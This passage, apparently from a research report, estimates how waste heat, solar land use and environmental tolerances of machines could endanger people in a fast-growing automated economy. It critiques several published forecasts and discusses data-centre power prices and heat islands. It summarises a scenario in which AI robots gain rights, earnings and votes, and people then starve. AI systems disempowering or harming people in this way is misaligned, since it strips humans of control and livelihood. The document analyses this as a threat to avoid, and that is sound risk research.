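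Growth would be slower at first, because today's economy makes many consumer goods and few of the machines that make other machines. Binder estimates that after full automation became possible, electricity generation would double in about four years and double again in another two. If total energy use followed the same path and then doubled every 1.2 years, it would reach the 1-kelvin level after about 10 years and the 6-kelvin level after about 13.

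Electricity is only part of the energy supply and averages about 3.7 terawatts. If only electricity grew, reaching the same heat would take 1 to 2.5 more doublings. The low end applies to nuclear plants, which release about three watts of heat for each watt of electricity.

Growth that starts from data centres alone needs about 8.5 more doublings, because 20 terawatts is about 360 times their present use. If they kept growing at 17% a year, they would take 70 to 77 years to reach the 6-kelvin level by themselves. No kind of energy use has grown that fast for so long from such a large base.

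Learning by practice would shorten the time to reach the heat limit, but by less than talk of doubling in days suggests. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate then doubles with every three doublings of output, each doubling takes about four-fifths as long as the one before. Energy use then reaches the 6-kelvin level in about four years, instead of seven and a half at a constant growth rate. If it takes five doublings to double the growth rate, energy use reaches that level in about five years. Most of the time goes into the first few doublings, so a delay at the start affects the total more than very fast growth at the end.

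### How the oceans delay the warming

The sea stores a great deal of heat, so the planet would not warm as soon as industry grew. A simple equation describes the delay, and it has the same form as the earlier one for environmental stress:

C dT/dt = Q − λT

T is the warming so far, Q is the waste heat, and λ is again about 1.2 watts per square metre for each kelvin. C is the heat needed to warm the upper ocean by 1 kelvin. For the top 100 metres, this is about 9 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, sustained for a year. Waste heat of 20 watts per square metre would therefore warm that water by roughly 2 kelvin in the first year. The warming would slow as the surface lost more heat to space and to deeper water.

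Over decades, more of the ocean absorbs heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, quote a heat capacity for the whole climate system that is about three times as large. With that value, the same waste heat would warm the surface by 0.7 kelvin a year.

If waste heat grows at a steady rate g, the warming approaches T = Q/(λ + gC). When energy use doubles every year, g is 0.69, and at any moment the planet has warmed by only about a sixth of what the current level of waste heat would eventually cause. Industry could be emitting enough heat to eventually cause 6 kelvin of warming when the planet had warmed by just 1 kelvin. At 2% growth, between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the eventual warming would already have occurred, so temperature is a much better warning sign when growth is slow.

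If industry then stopped growing but kept running, the planet would continue towards 6 kelvin of warming. It would pass 3 kelvin after 4 to 13 years, depending on how quickly the heat spread into deep water. The oceans would give people some time to respond, but would also make the danger look much smaller than it was.

Waste heat stops when the machines stop, whereas much of the carbon dioxide from a power station stays in the air for centuries. Shutting the machines down at 1 kelvin of warming would therefore avoid most of the warming still to come, as long as the climate had not already jumped to a hotter state. The delay in warming protects land less than sea, because land stores far less heat.

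### Would the oceans boil?

Boiling the oceans, which writers on this subject often mention, would take far longer than killing everyone on land. Nachtrieb and Smith give the volume of seawater as 1.386 billion cubic kilometres, which weighs about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms. Its average temperature is about 4 °C, and heating it to 100 °C would take about 5.4 × 10²⁶ joules. At 10¹⁷ watts, or 5,000 times present energy use, that would take at least 170 years. Turning the water into steam would take about 3.2 × 10²⁷ joules, or another 1,000 years. Both times are minimums, calculated as if no heat escaped to space.

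The surface would become deadly much sooner. At 10¹⁷ watts, waste heat would average almost 200 watts per square metre and could warm the top 100 metres of the sea by about 20 kelvin in the first year. People would die of heat within a few years, while the deep ocean was still close to freezing.

### Published forecasts

Nachtrieb and Smith calculated that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C in 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year. They took this growth rate from data centres but applied it to all the energy the world uses, which makes the date too early. This error is nearly cancelled out by their choice of a temperature far above what people could survive, which delays the date. If data centres alone grew by 15% a year, they would reach the 6-kelvin level in about 74 years. The forecast depends on several decades of unbroken growth, and Nachtrieb and Smith list reasons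 why growth might slow, including the price of energy and more efficient computing.

The economist Wim Naudé gives a much earlier date. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026), he supposes that a superintelligent AI raises economic growth to 35% a year, and he calculates that the average surface temperature would reach 100 °C about 26 years later. He assumes that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast as the economy, or 31.5% a year, but mistakenly puts 35% into the formula. The correct result is 30 years, which he gives elsewhere in the paper. The factor of 0.9 is also doubtful because it is a correlation, which measures how closely two quantities move together, not how much energy an extra dollar of output requires.

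Naudé describes this as boiling the oceans, although a surface at 100 °C would still have cold water beneath it. He accepts that people would probably die before then. At his assumed growth rate, energy use would reach the 6-kelvin level in about 17 years. It would double every 2.2 years, which is not extreme compared with Binder's rate. The weak point is his assumption that this growth would start as soon as somebody invented a superintelligence, without first taking years to build robots and factories.

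Zhu and Zhu give the shortest estimate, 6.5 years, but it is a forecast of greenhouse warming. They estimate that the planet is 0.3 °C away from 1.5 °C of warming, and that warming it that much would take 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth now gains about 2.19 × 10²² joules a year because it absorbs more energy than it sends to space. At that rate, it would reach 1.5 °C in 6.5 years.

The paper calls this yearly gain "un-emitted waste heat", and one equation treats it as the sum of heat from human energy use and heat from AI. Elsewhere, the paper correctly names carbon emissions as the main cause of the gain. All the energy people use equals only about 3% of the gain, and the electricity for data centres less than 0.01%, so closing every data centre would hardly change the 6.5-year figure.

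The paper also suggests that uncontrolled AI growth could shorten the deadline to four or five years. For waste heat to do that, AI would have to use an average of 200 to 440 terawatts over those years, which is 10 to 22 times the world's current energy use. Ecosystems are not known to collapse all at once at 1.5 °C, although the paper implies that they do.

In a companion paper, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that AI could make up for its own heat by reducing waste, for instance by finding better routes for cargo ships. Saving fuel this way could help by cutting carbon emissions, but the direct reduction in heat would make little difference, since even ending all human energy use would remove only that 3%.

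In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas used heat to estimate how fast microscopic robots could safely multiply by consuming living matter. He assumed that they would release about 100 million joules for each kilogram they processed. He found that robots working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would take around 20 months to consume the living world. Faster robots would release heat more quickly, which Freitas hoped would help the authorities find them in time. With growth that fast, though, the oceans would hide most of the warming at first, so the authorities would have to look for hot spots on the ground rather than rely on the global average temperature.

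## Would people run short of land, food or power first?

People could run short of food before waste heat endangered them, but probably only if they had already lost most of their income and political power. Solar farms would cover all the world's farmland if they supplied about 25 to 50 times today's energy use. The same amount of nuclear or fusion power would eventually warm the planet by only about 1 kelvin. Poor people would go hungry long before all the farmland was gone, because food would become more expensive as farmland became scarcer.

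People and AI already compete most directly for electricity. Data centres have raised wholesale electricity prices in parts of the United States, although researchers disagree about their effect on household bills. Data centres still use little water and land.

### How farming could stop paying

Critch and Tsimerman describe a scenario they call "unintentional omnicide", in which nearly everybody dies although nobody set out to kill them. They offer it as a possibility to avoid, not as a forecast.

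The scenario begins in 2026 with language models that handle companies' correspondence. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and professionals increasingly need one to keep up at work. People befriend the robots, and some countries eventually give certain robots the same legal rights as people. Politicians promise to follow the advice of AI systems, which later stand for office.

In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons with their own earnings. They soon do almost all work better than people and become the world's main producers and consumers. Only a tiny fraction of people still matter to the economy, as owners of robots in places that allow it. People also become a minority of voters.

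Then, in one region after another, land becomes more profitable under solar panels or other infrastructure for machines than under crops. Food supplies shrink, and fewer people can afford to eat. People protest, but they have neither the money nor the votes to change anything, and machines kill those who turn to violence. Within a few years after farming ends worldwide, most of the remaining people starve or die from other side effects of the machine economy.

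The dates look much too early, since there were still fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when Forethought made its estimates. The story also doesn't depend on robots having legal rights. If a few companies owned all the robots, those companies' spending would determine how landowners used their fields. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells an earlier story of this kind, much like Critch and Russell's example of automated firms that trade mostly among themselves.

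The scenario depends on nearly everybody losing both their income and their influence over government. If people still had either one, they could keep some land for food.

### What people need and what they could pay

People need very little energy as food. Each person needs 100 to 140 watts, so 8 billion people need about 1 terawatt. That is a twentieth of today's energy use and would be a thousandth of a petawatt economy's.

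Growing this food takes a lot of land because crops store only a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on them. According to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025), farmland covers 48 million square kilometres, more than a third of all land, with about 16 million used for crops and 32 million for pasture. A terawatt of food from this area works out to 0.02 watts per square metre, whereas a solar farm produces 10 to 20.

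Landowners compare uses of land by the money they bring in rather than the energy they produce. FAO values the world's farm output at almost $900 per hectare a year. At 10 watts per square metre, a hectare of solar farm produces 876 megawatt-hours a year, which would sell for about $35,000 at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour. Today most of that money pays for panels, power lines and loans. Automated factories could make the equipment much cheaper, and landowners could then keep more of the revenue.

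Suppose the landowner could keep half, or about $17,500 per hectare a year. The world has 0.19 hectares of cropland per person, so outbidding solar companies for that land would cost each person about $3,300 a year, excluding the cost of growing the crops. Most people in rich countries could afford this, but somebody living on $3 a day has only about $1,100 a year. If electricity sold for $10 per megawatt-hour, the cost would fall to about $830. Cheap electricity would therefore protect people's food supply by reducing what solar companies could pay for land.

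Whether people could still earn such sums is less clear than some economic models suggest. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) concludes that wages fall towards zero as AI capital, meaning machines that can replace workers, grows without limit. It uses a type of model that economists usually write as

Y = (Σ δᵢXᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, each X is the amount of one input, such as human labour or machines, and each δ is that input's weight. The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace another, and it equals 1 if they are perfect substitutes. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker would add to output:

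wage = δ_L L^(ρ−1) Y^(1−ρ)

L is the number of workers and δ_L is the weight of their labour. As machines increase output, this wage rises if ρ is below 1 and stays the same if ρ equals 1. If ρ is above 0, labour's share of total income falls towards zero, but workers could still afford as much as before, or more.

That reassuring result assumes that nothing else runs short. If more robots had to share the same land and minerals, each extra hour of work would add less, until it was worth no more than an hour of a robot's time costs. A robot that cost $10,000, lasted five years and never stopped would cost about 23 cents an hour, plus a few cents for electricity. A person who did the same work at the same speed for 2,000 hours a year would earn about $500. So scarce land could lower wages and raise food prices at the same time.

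Rising wages might also give people a false sense of security. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) describes how wages could rise at first, while AI makes workers more productive, then fall once firms use AI to replace them.

People can starve for lack of money even when there is nearly enough food. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen calculated that Bengal had only about 5% less food in 1943 than its average over the previous five years, yet two to three million people died in that year's famine and its aftermath. Wartime spending had raised rice prices much faster than farm labourers' wages. Some historians think the harvest was worse than Sen's figures show, but few dispute that the loss of buying power made the famine deadlier.

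Energy production has already competed with food on a small scale. Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker estimated in 2013 that American rules requiring ethanol in petrol diverted about 5% of the calories in the world's staple crops to fuel and raised the price of those crops by 20 to 30%. Solar farms on even a small share of the world's cropland could likewise raise food prices enough to affect the poorest people.

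### How much land a solar economy would take

Large solar farms now achieve close to 10 watts per square metre. *One hundred percent renewable energy generation in 2030* (2021) puts the average peak capacity of several large plants at 42.8 watts per square metre of site. Over a year, American plants produce 25.6% of what they would at constant peak output, which gives an average of 11 watts per square metre. *Assessment of East-West (E-W) and South-North (S-N) facing Vertical Bifacial Photovoltaic Modules* (2025) lists two very large Indian solar parks, Bhadla and Pavagada, with peak capacities of about 40 watts per square metre. A smaller park in Mizoram has about 25.

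Reaching 20 watts per square metre would take more efficient panels or less space between them. Much of the world's farmland is cloudier than the sites of the largest solar farms, so even 10 may be optimistic for present technology. The table uses both values and compares the results with today's 20 terawatts.

| Surface | Area (million km²) | Solar output | Compared with energy use today |
|---|---|---|---|
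| Cropland | 16 | 160 to 320 TW | 8 to 16 times |
| Pasture | 32 | 320 to 640 TW | 16 to 32 times |
| All farmland | 48 | 480 to 960 TW | 24 to 48 times |
| Deserts outside Antarctica | 35 | 350 to 700 TW | 17 to 35 times |
| Roofs | 0.2 | 2 to 4 TW | 0.1 to 0.2 times |
| Sea | 361 | 3,600 to 7,200 TW | 180 to 360 times |

With climate feedbacks, about 600 terawatts of nuclear or fusion power would eventually warm the Earth by 1 kelvin. That much power is within the range estimated for solar panels covering all farmland. Warming of 6 kelvin would take about 3,700 terawatts. If energy use kept doubling, a solar economy confined to farmland would therefore run out of space two to three doublings before a nuclear economy reached that level.

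Whether people run short of land before waste heat becomes dangerous depends largely on the energy source. An economy that ran on nuclear power would not need farmland for energy. Its factories and mines would take some land, but people might still have most of their farmland when the heat became dangerous.

Solar farms still cover very little of the planet. The world's solar capacity passed 2 terawatts at peak output in 2024, and putting all of those panels on farmland would cover about 0.1% of it. Covering the rest would take about ten more doublings, or 20 years if capacity doubled every two years. Half of the farmland would disappear during the last doubling. Three doublings before the end, seven-eighths of it would still be free, so the loss might not look urgent.

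### Deserts, roofs and the sea

Machines need neither rain nor fertile soil, so they could use deserts instead of farmland. *One hundred percent renewable energy generation in 2030* estimates that about 2 million square kilometres of solar farms could supply all the energy the world would need in 2030. This is less than 6% of the paper's figure for desert area.

Deserts would provide a great deal of energy, but building on them first would not delay a farmland shortage by much. If machines covered all the deserts before any farmland, farmland would run out at most 0.8 doublings later than if they had started with it, or about ten months at one doubling a year. The true delay would be shorter because herders already use some deserts as pasture.

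Solar developers today don't choose deserts first, either. *Optimizing Utility-Scale Solar Siting for Local Economic Benefits and Regional Decarbonization* (2025) reports that 86% of large solar plants in the part of the United States it examined stand mainly on farmland. Fields are flat, open and often close to roads and power lines. An automated industry could build its factories in the desert next to the panels, which would remove much of farmland's advantage.

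Solar panels on roofs would produce far too little power to matter. Siddharth Joshi and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the world's roofs could produce an average of about 3 terawatts. Solar panels can also share a field with crops if the panels stand upright in widely spaced rows, but they then produce less power per hectare than an ordinary solar farm.

The sea has more than seven times the area of all farmland. Floating solar panels already work on lakes and near the shore. Panels in the open ocean would have to survive storms and salt, and large arrays would shade the plankton that fish depend on. Automated shipyards might make such arrays affordable. If they did, farmland would no longer be the natural limit for a solar economy, and machines could leave that land to people with little loss.

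### Whether lost farmland is a shortage or a damaged habitat

When a solar farm replaces a field, it uses up sunlit ground that crops also need, which is exploitative competition. The construction is also habitat degradation, because it destroys the habitat of the people, animals and plants that lived there. If the new owner fences and guards the land, that adds interference competition.

In a solar economy, shortages would be the earlier danger only if converted land is counted as a shortage rather than as degradation. The classification doesn't change what happens to people, so it is more useful to ask what would protect them. A family with its own farm or enough money can still eat when farmland is lost, but it cannot buy a cooler climate. In this respect, losing farmland is more like a shortage than like waste heat, at least while some farmland remains.

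This protection weakens as more land is converted. Solar farms and factories can change the temperature and drainage of the land around them, so farmers who refused to sell might still harvest less. People who own no land don't have this protection.

### Data centres and electricity prices

Economists seem to disagree about how data centres affect electricity prices. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, estimated that data centres had raised American wholesale prices by 2 to 6% on average. Their model chose the cheapest available power stations for each hour from 2021 to 2025, with and without the data centres' demand. More demand brings more expensive power stations into use, and the most expensive one running sets the price for all of them.

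The increase was more than 10% in the region that includes northern Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centres in the country. Texas has the second-most data centre capacity, but prices there rose by less than $1 per megawatt-hour, probably because it has built so many new power plants. For 2028, Kay and colleagues project increases of about 20% in moderate scenarios. Prices could rise by 50% if every planned data centre opened and ran at full power all the time, which they consider very unlikely.

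*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) found instead that data centres lowered the average household's electricity price by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. Household prices include the cost of power lines and other equipment, which new customers such as data centres help pay for. Lasting demand also leads companies to build new power plants, which may be cheaper to run than old ones.

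A simple comparison between states could mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore predicted where data centres would go from the length of highway that a 1947 national plan had assigned to each state. Telephone companies later laid fibre-optic cables along these highways, and the cables attracted data centres. The method works only if the plan affected electricity prices solely through data centres, after allowing for population and income. The plan is a fairly weak predictor of where data centres went, although the result passed a test designed for weak predictors.

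The two findings are compatible. Kay and colleagues held the supply of power plants fixed and measured wholesale prices, which are only part of a household's bill. Watten and colleagues measured what households paid, including the benefits of new construction. But their data end in 2024, and they warn that prices could rise if shortages of turbines, transformers or permits kept companies from building fast enough.

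That seems to have happened on the grid that PJM Interconnection runs for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions, normally three years ahead, in which it pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $269.92 for the following year, and has been between $325 and $334 since then. Price caps kept it from going higher. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for New Jersey's utility regulator, reports that average bills in the state rose by about 17 to 20% in 2025, partly because of these auctions. It names data centres as the main cause of the strain on supply.

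Higher prices have not brought in enough new power plants. Lahvis and colleagues blame slow permits, equipment shortages and investors' doubts that all the planned data centres will open. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) also found a lag in grid construction three years after a county got its first data centre. If supply took three years to respond while demand doubled every year, demand would have grown eightfold by the time the new plants opened. Households could therefore face severe power shortages even if there were enough sunlight and land to supply everybody eventually.

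PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four main capacity auctions to data centres, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Data centres accounted for a smaller share of total wholesale costs, at 9% of $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 covered by Howland's *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (2026). Total wholesale costs rose by 46% in that period.

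Governments and grid operators have begun to protect households. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to keep the cost of data centres off consumers' bills, although the market monitor for the grid operator PJM says that PJM's rules make this impossible. PJM has since proposed that, from June 2027, it could cut power during heatwaves and cold snaps to large new customers that had not arranged their own supply. Chilsen (2026), in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*, welcomes the plan on behalf of an Illinois consumer group but notes that it needs help from the states. Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, reports that in November state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast.

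### Water and farmland today

Data centres use much less water than their critics often suppose. AgWeb's *Land Rush* puts their use in the United States at 18 billion gallons a year, compared with 500 billion for golf courses and more than 40 trillion for farming, which is over 2,000 times as much.

The figure seems to include only the water that data centres use for cooling. Power stations also evaporate water generating electricity for data centres, and researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that this took about 211 billion gallons in 2023. Even the combined total is about half a per cent of what farms use. But national totals can hide local shortages, since one data centre can strain the water supply of a small town in a dry area.

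Data centres also occupy a small part of the total land. Three large projects in Texas will take at least 16,000 acres (65 square kilometres), according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Texans converted over a hundred times as much farmland, more than 1.8 million acres, to other uses between 2017 and 2022. The United States had about 874 million acres of farmland in 2025, about 2.6 million acres (0.3%) less than a year earlier, according to Farm Policy News (2026). Data centres therefore can't explain much of the loss. The solar farms that might power automated industry in the future would need far more space than the data centres themselves.

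### How growth could feed people instead

The machines that compete for land could also make food much cheaper. Robots could farm more carefully, build greenhouses in deserts and supply them with desalinated seawater. People could also eat less meat from grazing animals, which would free much of the 32 million square kilometres of pasture without reducing cropland.

Food production may not need fields. Dorian Leger and colleagues calculated in 2021 that solar-powered factories could grow edible microbes and produce at least twice as many calories per hectare as any staple crop. If a tenth of the electricity ended up as food energy, feeding everybody would take about 10 terawatts, or 1% of the power used by a petawatt economy. Solar farms producing 10 watts per square metre would need 1 million square kilometres to supply that, an area equal to 2% of today's farmland.

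This is a strong objection to the idea that machine industry would have to starve people by taking their land. It is weaker against the scenario of Critch and Tsimerman, in which people starve because they have nothing to trade for food. Cheap food helps only those who can pay for it, and people who owned nothing would be unable to pay for even 1% of the economy's power.

Property could give people an income after their wages fell. If machines made land more valuable, a farmer could live on the rent from a few hectares of solar panels. Owners can also refuse to sell. Farm Policy News' *Farmers Increasingly Rejecting Data Center Bids For Land* (2026) describes farmers turning down offers from data centre developers, and conservative candidates who support them. But governments can override an owner's refusal. In Virginia, a county is trying to take 11 acres of riverside land from a farmer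 for a water intake, and AgWeb reports that this would disrupt his work on a much larger field.

Most city dwellers own no farmland, so they would depend on shares, pensions or public payments. Giving everyone $3,300 a year, the amount needed to outbid solar companies in the earlier example, would cost about $27 trillion a year. This is nearly a quarter of the world's current output, but less than 1% of the output of an economy 25 times as large. *The Future of Work and Capital* proposes taxing AI capital to fund such payments.

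Whether governments would do so depends on politics. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) thinks AI could create great abundance and freedom, but examines a less likely outcome in which it concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions. A government that raised its revenue from a few machine owners would depend less on everyone else, much as some oil-funded governments depend little on their citizens' taxes.

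Protecting farmland by law might be simpler than paying people enough to compete for it. Keeping solar farms off all the world's cropland would reduce the power available for machines by 160 to 320 terawatts, less than half of what solar farms in deserts could supply. Governments could adopt this rule now, while people still have the votes and own the land, and hardly any company would lose money.

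## Which changes to air, water and temperature harm people but not machines?

Heat, humidity, radiation and lack of oxygen would harm people well before they stopped machines designed to cope with them. Dust and corrosive gases can damage unprotected electronics at levels people hardly notice, but cheap filters keep them out. Machines would produce only a few per cent more on a cool, clean planet, which is too small a gain to stop growth before the heat became deadly to people.

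### Heat and humidity

A polluter can exclude a competitor only by outlasting it in the conditions the pollution creates. Computers tolerate hot air better than people, who depend on sweating to stay cool in it. A processor can run for years at 80 °C, and makers often design it to slow down only near 100 °C. Because it is so much hotter than the air, it can lose heat without evaporation.

The rest of the computer is more delicate. ASHRAE (2015), an American society of heating and cooling engineers, rates air-cooled class A2 servers for intake air of up to 35 °C and class A4 servers for up to 45 °C. Most data centre hardware belongs to A2 or the stricter class A1, according to TechTarget's *Data center temperature and humidity guidelines*.

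The classes also limit moisture. Even A4 equipment should not take in air with a dew point (the temperature at which moisture starts to condense) above 24 °C. Air at 45 °C with that much moisture has a wet-bulb temperature of about 29 °C. In hot, dry air, the Penn State volunteers could no longer keep a stable body temperature at wet-bulb temperatures of 25 to 28 °C, so an ordinary air-cooled server tolerates only slightly more heat and humidity than a person does.

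Liquid cooling makes the difference much larger. ASHRAE's class W4 covers computers that can be cooled with water as warm as 45 °C, without refrigeration. A cooling tower cools water by evaporating some of it into moving air, and can bring it to within a few degrees of the wet-bulb temperature. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, which would kill people within hours, the tower could supply water at about 40 °C and W4 computers would run normally. Existing technology could therefore keep computers working through the heat that 12 kelvin of warming would bring.

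Other machines vary in how much heat they can tolerate. The international standard for solar panels includes a test of 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85% humidity. The standard for large transformers is based on air that never exceeds 40 °C and averages no more than 20 °C over a year, and in hotter places transformers have to carry less power. Makers of lithium batteries usually advise against charging them above 45 °C.

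A power grid built for today's climate would work poorly on a much hotter planet. But if the number of machines doubled every year, seven-eighths of them would always be less than three years old, and engineers could keep adapting new ones to the heat.

In many places, heat would probably ruin harvests before it stopped computers, and farmers could not adapt crops nearly as fast as engineers could adapt machines. Wolfram Schlenker and Michael Roberts found in 2009 that American maize yields rise with temperature up to about 29 °C and fall steeply above it. Less than an hour at about 34 °C during flowering can make rice sterile.

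### Dust, corrosive gases and radiation

Hydrogen sulphide corrodes the copper and silver in circuits. ISA-71.04, a widely used industrial standard, associates its mildest class of corrosion with less than 3 parts per billion of the gas, while American health officials recommend that workers breathe no more than 10,000 parts per billion, for up to ten minutes. The standard's mildest class also allows up to 50 parts per billion of nitrogen oxides, half the American one-hour outdoor limit for nitrogen dioxide.

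Moisture speeds up the corrosion caused by polluted air, so ASHRAE's *Thermal Guidelines for Data Processing Environments* recommends different conditions for clean and polluted air. Operators test the air by leaving small metal strips, called coupons, in the room and measuring how fast the metal corrodes. Dust can also block airflow, and salty dust can absorb enough moisture to conduct electricity.

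Data centre owners have a reason to filter the air in their computer rooms, but not to clean the air outside. They can recirculate the same air, and filters cost little compared with the chips. People can filter the air in their homes too, but they and their livestock still have to go outdoors.

Solar panels also have to stay outdoors, where haze dims the sunlight. Bart Sweerts and colleagues estimated in 2019 that changes in sunlight, mostly caused by air pollution, had cut the potential output of solar panels in China by 11 to 15% since 1960. An economy that ran on solar power would benefit somewhat from clear skies, but if it doubled every year, it could make up such a loss in about two to three months.

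Computers tolerate far more radiation than people. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes proton-beam tests of whether Google's AI chips could work in orbit. The memory became unreliable after a dose of 20 gray (a gray is one joule of absorbed radiation per kilogram), but radiation caused no permanent failure at doses of up to 150 gray, the highest tested. Without treatment, a whole-body dose of about 4 gray kills roughly half of the people who receive it.

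After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan evacuated areas where people might receive 20 millisieverts a year. For gamma rays that is 0.02 gray, so at that rate the chip's memory would take about 1,000 years to absorb 20 gray. The chip also made about one undetected error for every 0.17 gray, which software would have to catch. Other parts may tolerate less radiation than the chip, since several robots broke down inside Fukushima's damaged reactors, where the radiation was far stronger.

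The limits in this table are not strictly comparable, because some of them mark serious harm and others include a safety margin.

| Hazard | People and crops | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Humid heat (wet-bulb temperature) | 25 to 31 °C for a stable body temperature | About 29 °C for A4 servers, about 40 °C for W4 liquid cooling |
| Hot air | Maize yields fall above 29 °C | 35 °C for A2 servers, 45 °C for A4 |
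| Hydrogen sulphide | 10,000 parts per billion for ten minutes | 3 parts per billion |
| Radiation | About 4 gray | 20 gray before memory faults |
| Oxygen | About half of today's level, after adapting | None, except for engines that burn fuel |

### What machines would gain from a cooler planet

Power stations that run on heat become less efficient as their surroundings warm. For a plant working between 800 and 300 kelvin, 12 kelvin of warming would lower the maximum efficiency from 62.5% to 61%, a loss of about 2.4% of its output. Solar panels lose roughly 0.35% of their output for each kelvin of warming, or about 4% for 12 kelvin.

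Cooling also becomes more expensive. Moving an amount of heat Q from a room at temperature T_in to warmer air outside at T_out takes work of at least

W = Q(T_out − T_in)/T_in

Keeping a room at 27 °C takes energy equal to at least 2.7% of the heat removed when the outside air is at 35 °C, and at least 6.7% when it is at 47 °C. Real cooling systems use several times as much. Fans and some chips also draw more power in warm air, according to ASHRAE. DatacenterDynamics' *The common misconceptions of using the ASHRAE thermal guidelines* warns that a badly chosen room temperature can reduce the computing done per watt.

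Computing must also release a minimum amount of heat. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This minimum is 2.76 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 288 K and 4% higher at 300 K. Today's AI chips use around 10⁻¹² joules for each arithmetic operation, several hundred million times the minimum for one bit. Each operation handles many bits, but the chips still use so much more energy than the minimum that a few degrees of warming would hardly matter.

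Altogether, 12 kelvin of warming might reduce machines' output by about 5%. An economy that doubled every year would make up that loss in four weeks.

A simple calculation shows how weak this incentive is. Suppose that output Y is proportional to energy use P, in petawatts, that each petawatt warms the planet by 1.6 kelvin, and that each kelvin reduces output by a fraction c. Then

Y ∝ P(1 − 1.6cP)

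Output is highest when P = 1/(3.2c). If c is 0.4%, that is 78 petawatts, far beyond the level at which a runaway greenhouse could begin. For output to peak at 7.3 petawatts, which causes 12 kelvin of warming, each kelvin would have to reduce output by over 4%, about ten times the 0.4% figure. This assumes a single owner who bears the whole loss. Competing owners would expand further, since each would bear only part of it.

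A runaway greenhouse would destroy machines too, so it gives them a much stronger reason to stop adding heat. But the best estimates suggest it would begin at about 12 petawatts of waste heat or more, when the heat would already be lethal in most inhabited regions.

James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia theory, which treats Earth and its living things as one self-regulating system, was more hopeful. In his book *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that intelligent machines, which he called cyborgs, would soon surpass people. In the Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, he said that in their own interests they would be "obliged to join us in the project to keep the planet cool". The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* reports that he expected them to preserve living things for this purpose, and probably to cool the planet by other means too.

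Lovelock thought machines would need living things because plants cool the Earth. The NZ Herald describes his example of a conifer that stays cooler than a slate roof on a hot day because it evaporates water. This is a good reason for machines to keep some vegetation until they have a substitute, such as reflective surfaces. But they would only need to keep the planet cool enough for themselves, and the limits above suggest that temperatures they can tolerate could be much too hot for people.

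His argument is about survival, not about reducing the energy used in computing. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković argued in 2017 that advanced civilisations might lie dormant for billions of years until the universe had cooled, so that computing would take less energy. Nobody prominent seems to have argued that machines would chill the Earth for this reason, and they would gain little by it. Cooling the planet by 30 kelvin would lower kT ln 2, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, by only about 10%. It would also cover most of the planet in ice, which would be as bad for people as the heat. Dimming the Sun to do this would reduce the power available to a solar economy.

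### How much data centres warm their surroundings

The best direct measurements of how data centres warm the air around them come from Phoenix, where researchers drove cars with fast temperature sensors around four sites of 36 to 169 megawatts between June and October 2025. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that the air downwind was on average 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than the air upwind, and at most about 2.2 °C warmer. The warming was detectable up to about 500 metres away.

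The team used several cars to compare both sides of a site at the same time, so changes in the weather should not have affected the result much. But four sites in one desert city are a small sample. An extra degree or so is a burden in a place as hot as Phoenix, and it leads people to run their air conditioners harder, which releases more heat into the street.

Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026) made a more alarming claim in *The data heat island effect*, and it attracted much more attention. They used satellite records from 2004 to 2024 to compare the land surface temperature around thousands of data centres outside dense cities when each one opened with the average over the previous years. The surface was about 2 °C warmer on average, with an increase of 1 °C up to 4.5 kilometres away. They estimated that more than 340 million people could be affected.

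The blogger Andy Masley replied that the satellites had mostly detected new buildings. On a sunny day, roofs and car parks can be 20 °C hotter than the grass they replace, and each satellite pixel averages the two. He also calculated how much waste heat could contribute. A 100-megawatt data centre would release 12.5 watts per square metre if it spread all its heat over the ground within 1.6 kilometres. Ground that is 1 °C warmer loses at least 10 to 15 watts per square metre more, so even in this impossible case the ground would warm by at most 1.25 °C. The satellites recorded 1.5 °C at that distance, and Masley estimates that waste heat actually contributed 1 to 3% of the recorded warming.

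He admits he cannot explain why the temperature jumps in the month a data centre opens instead of rising during construction. But waste heat does not explain the jump either, because operators add servers over months or years. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, adds that most of the sites used only about 10 to 20 megawatts and predated the AI boom. Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which serves the data centre industry, but he expects waste heat to become a bigger problem as sites grow.

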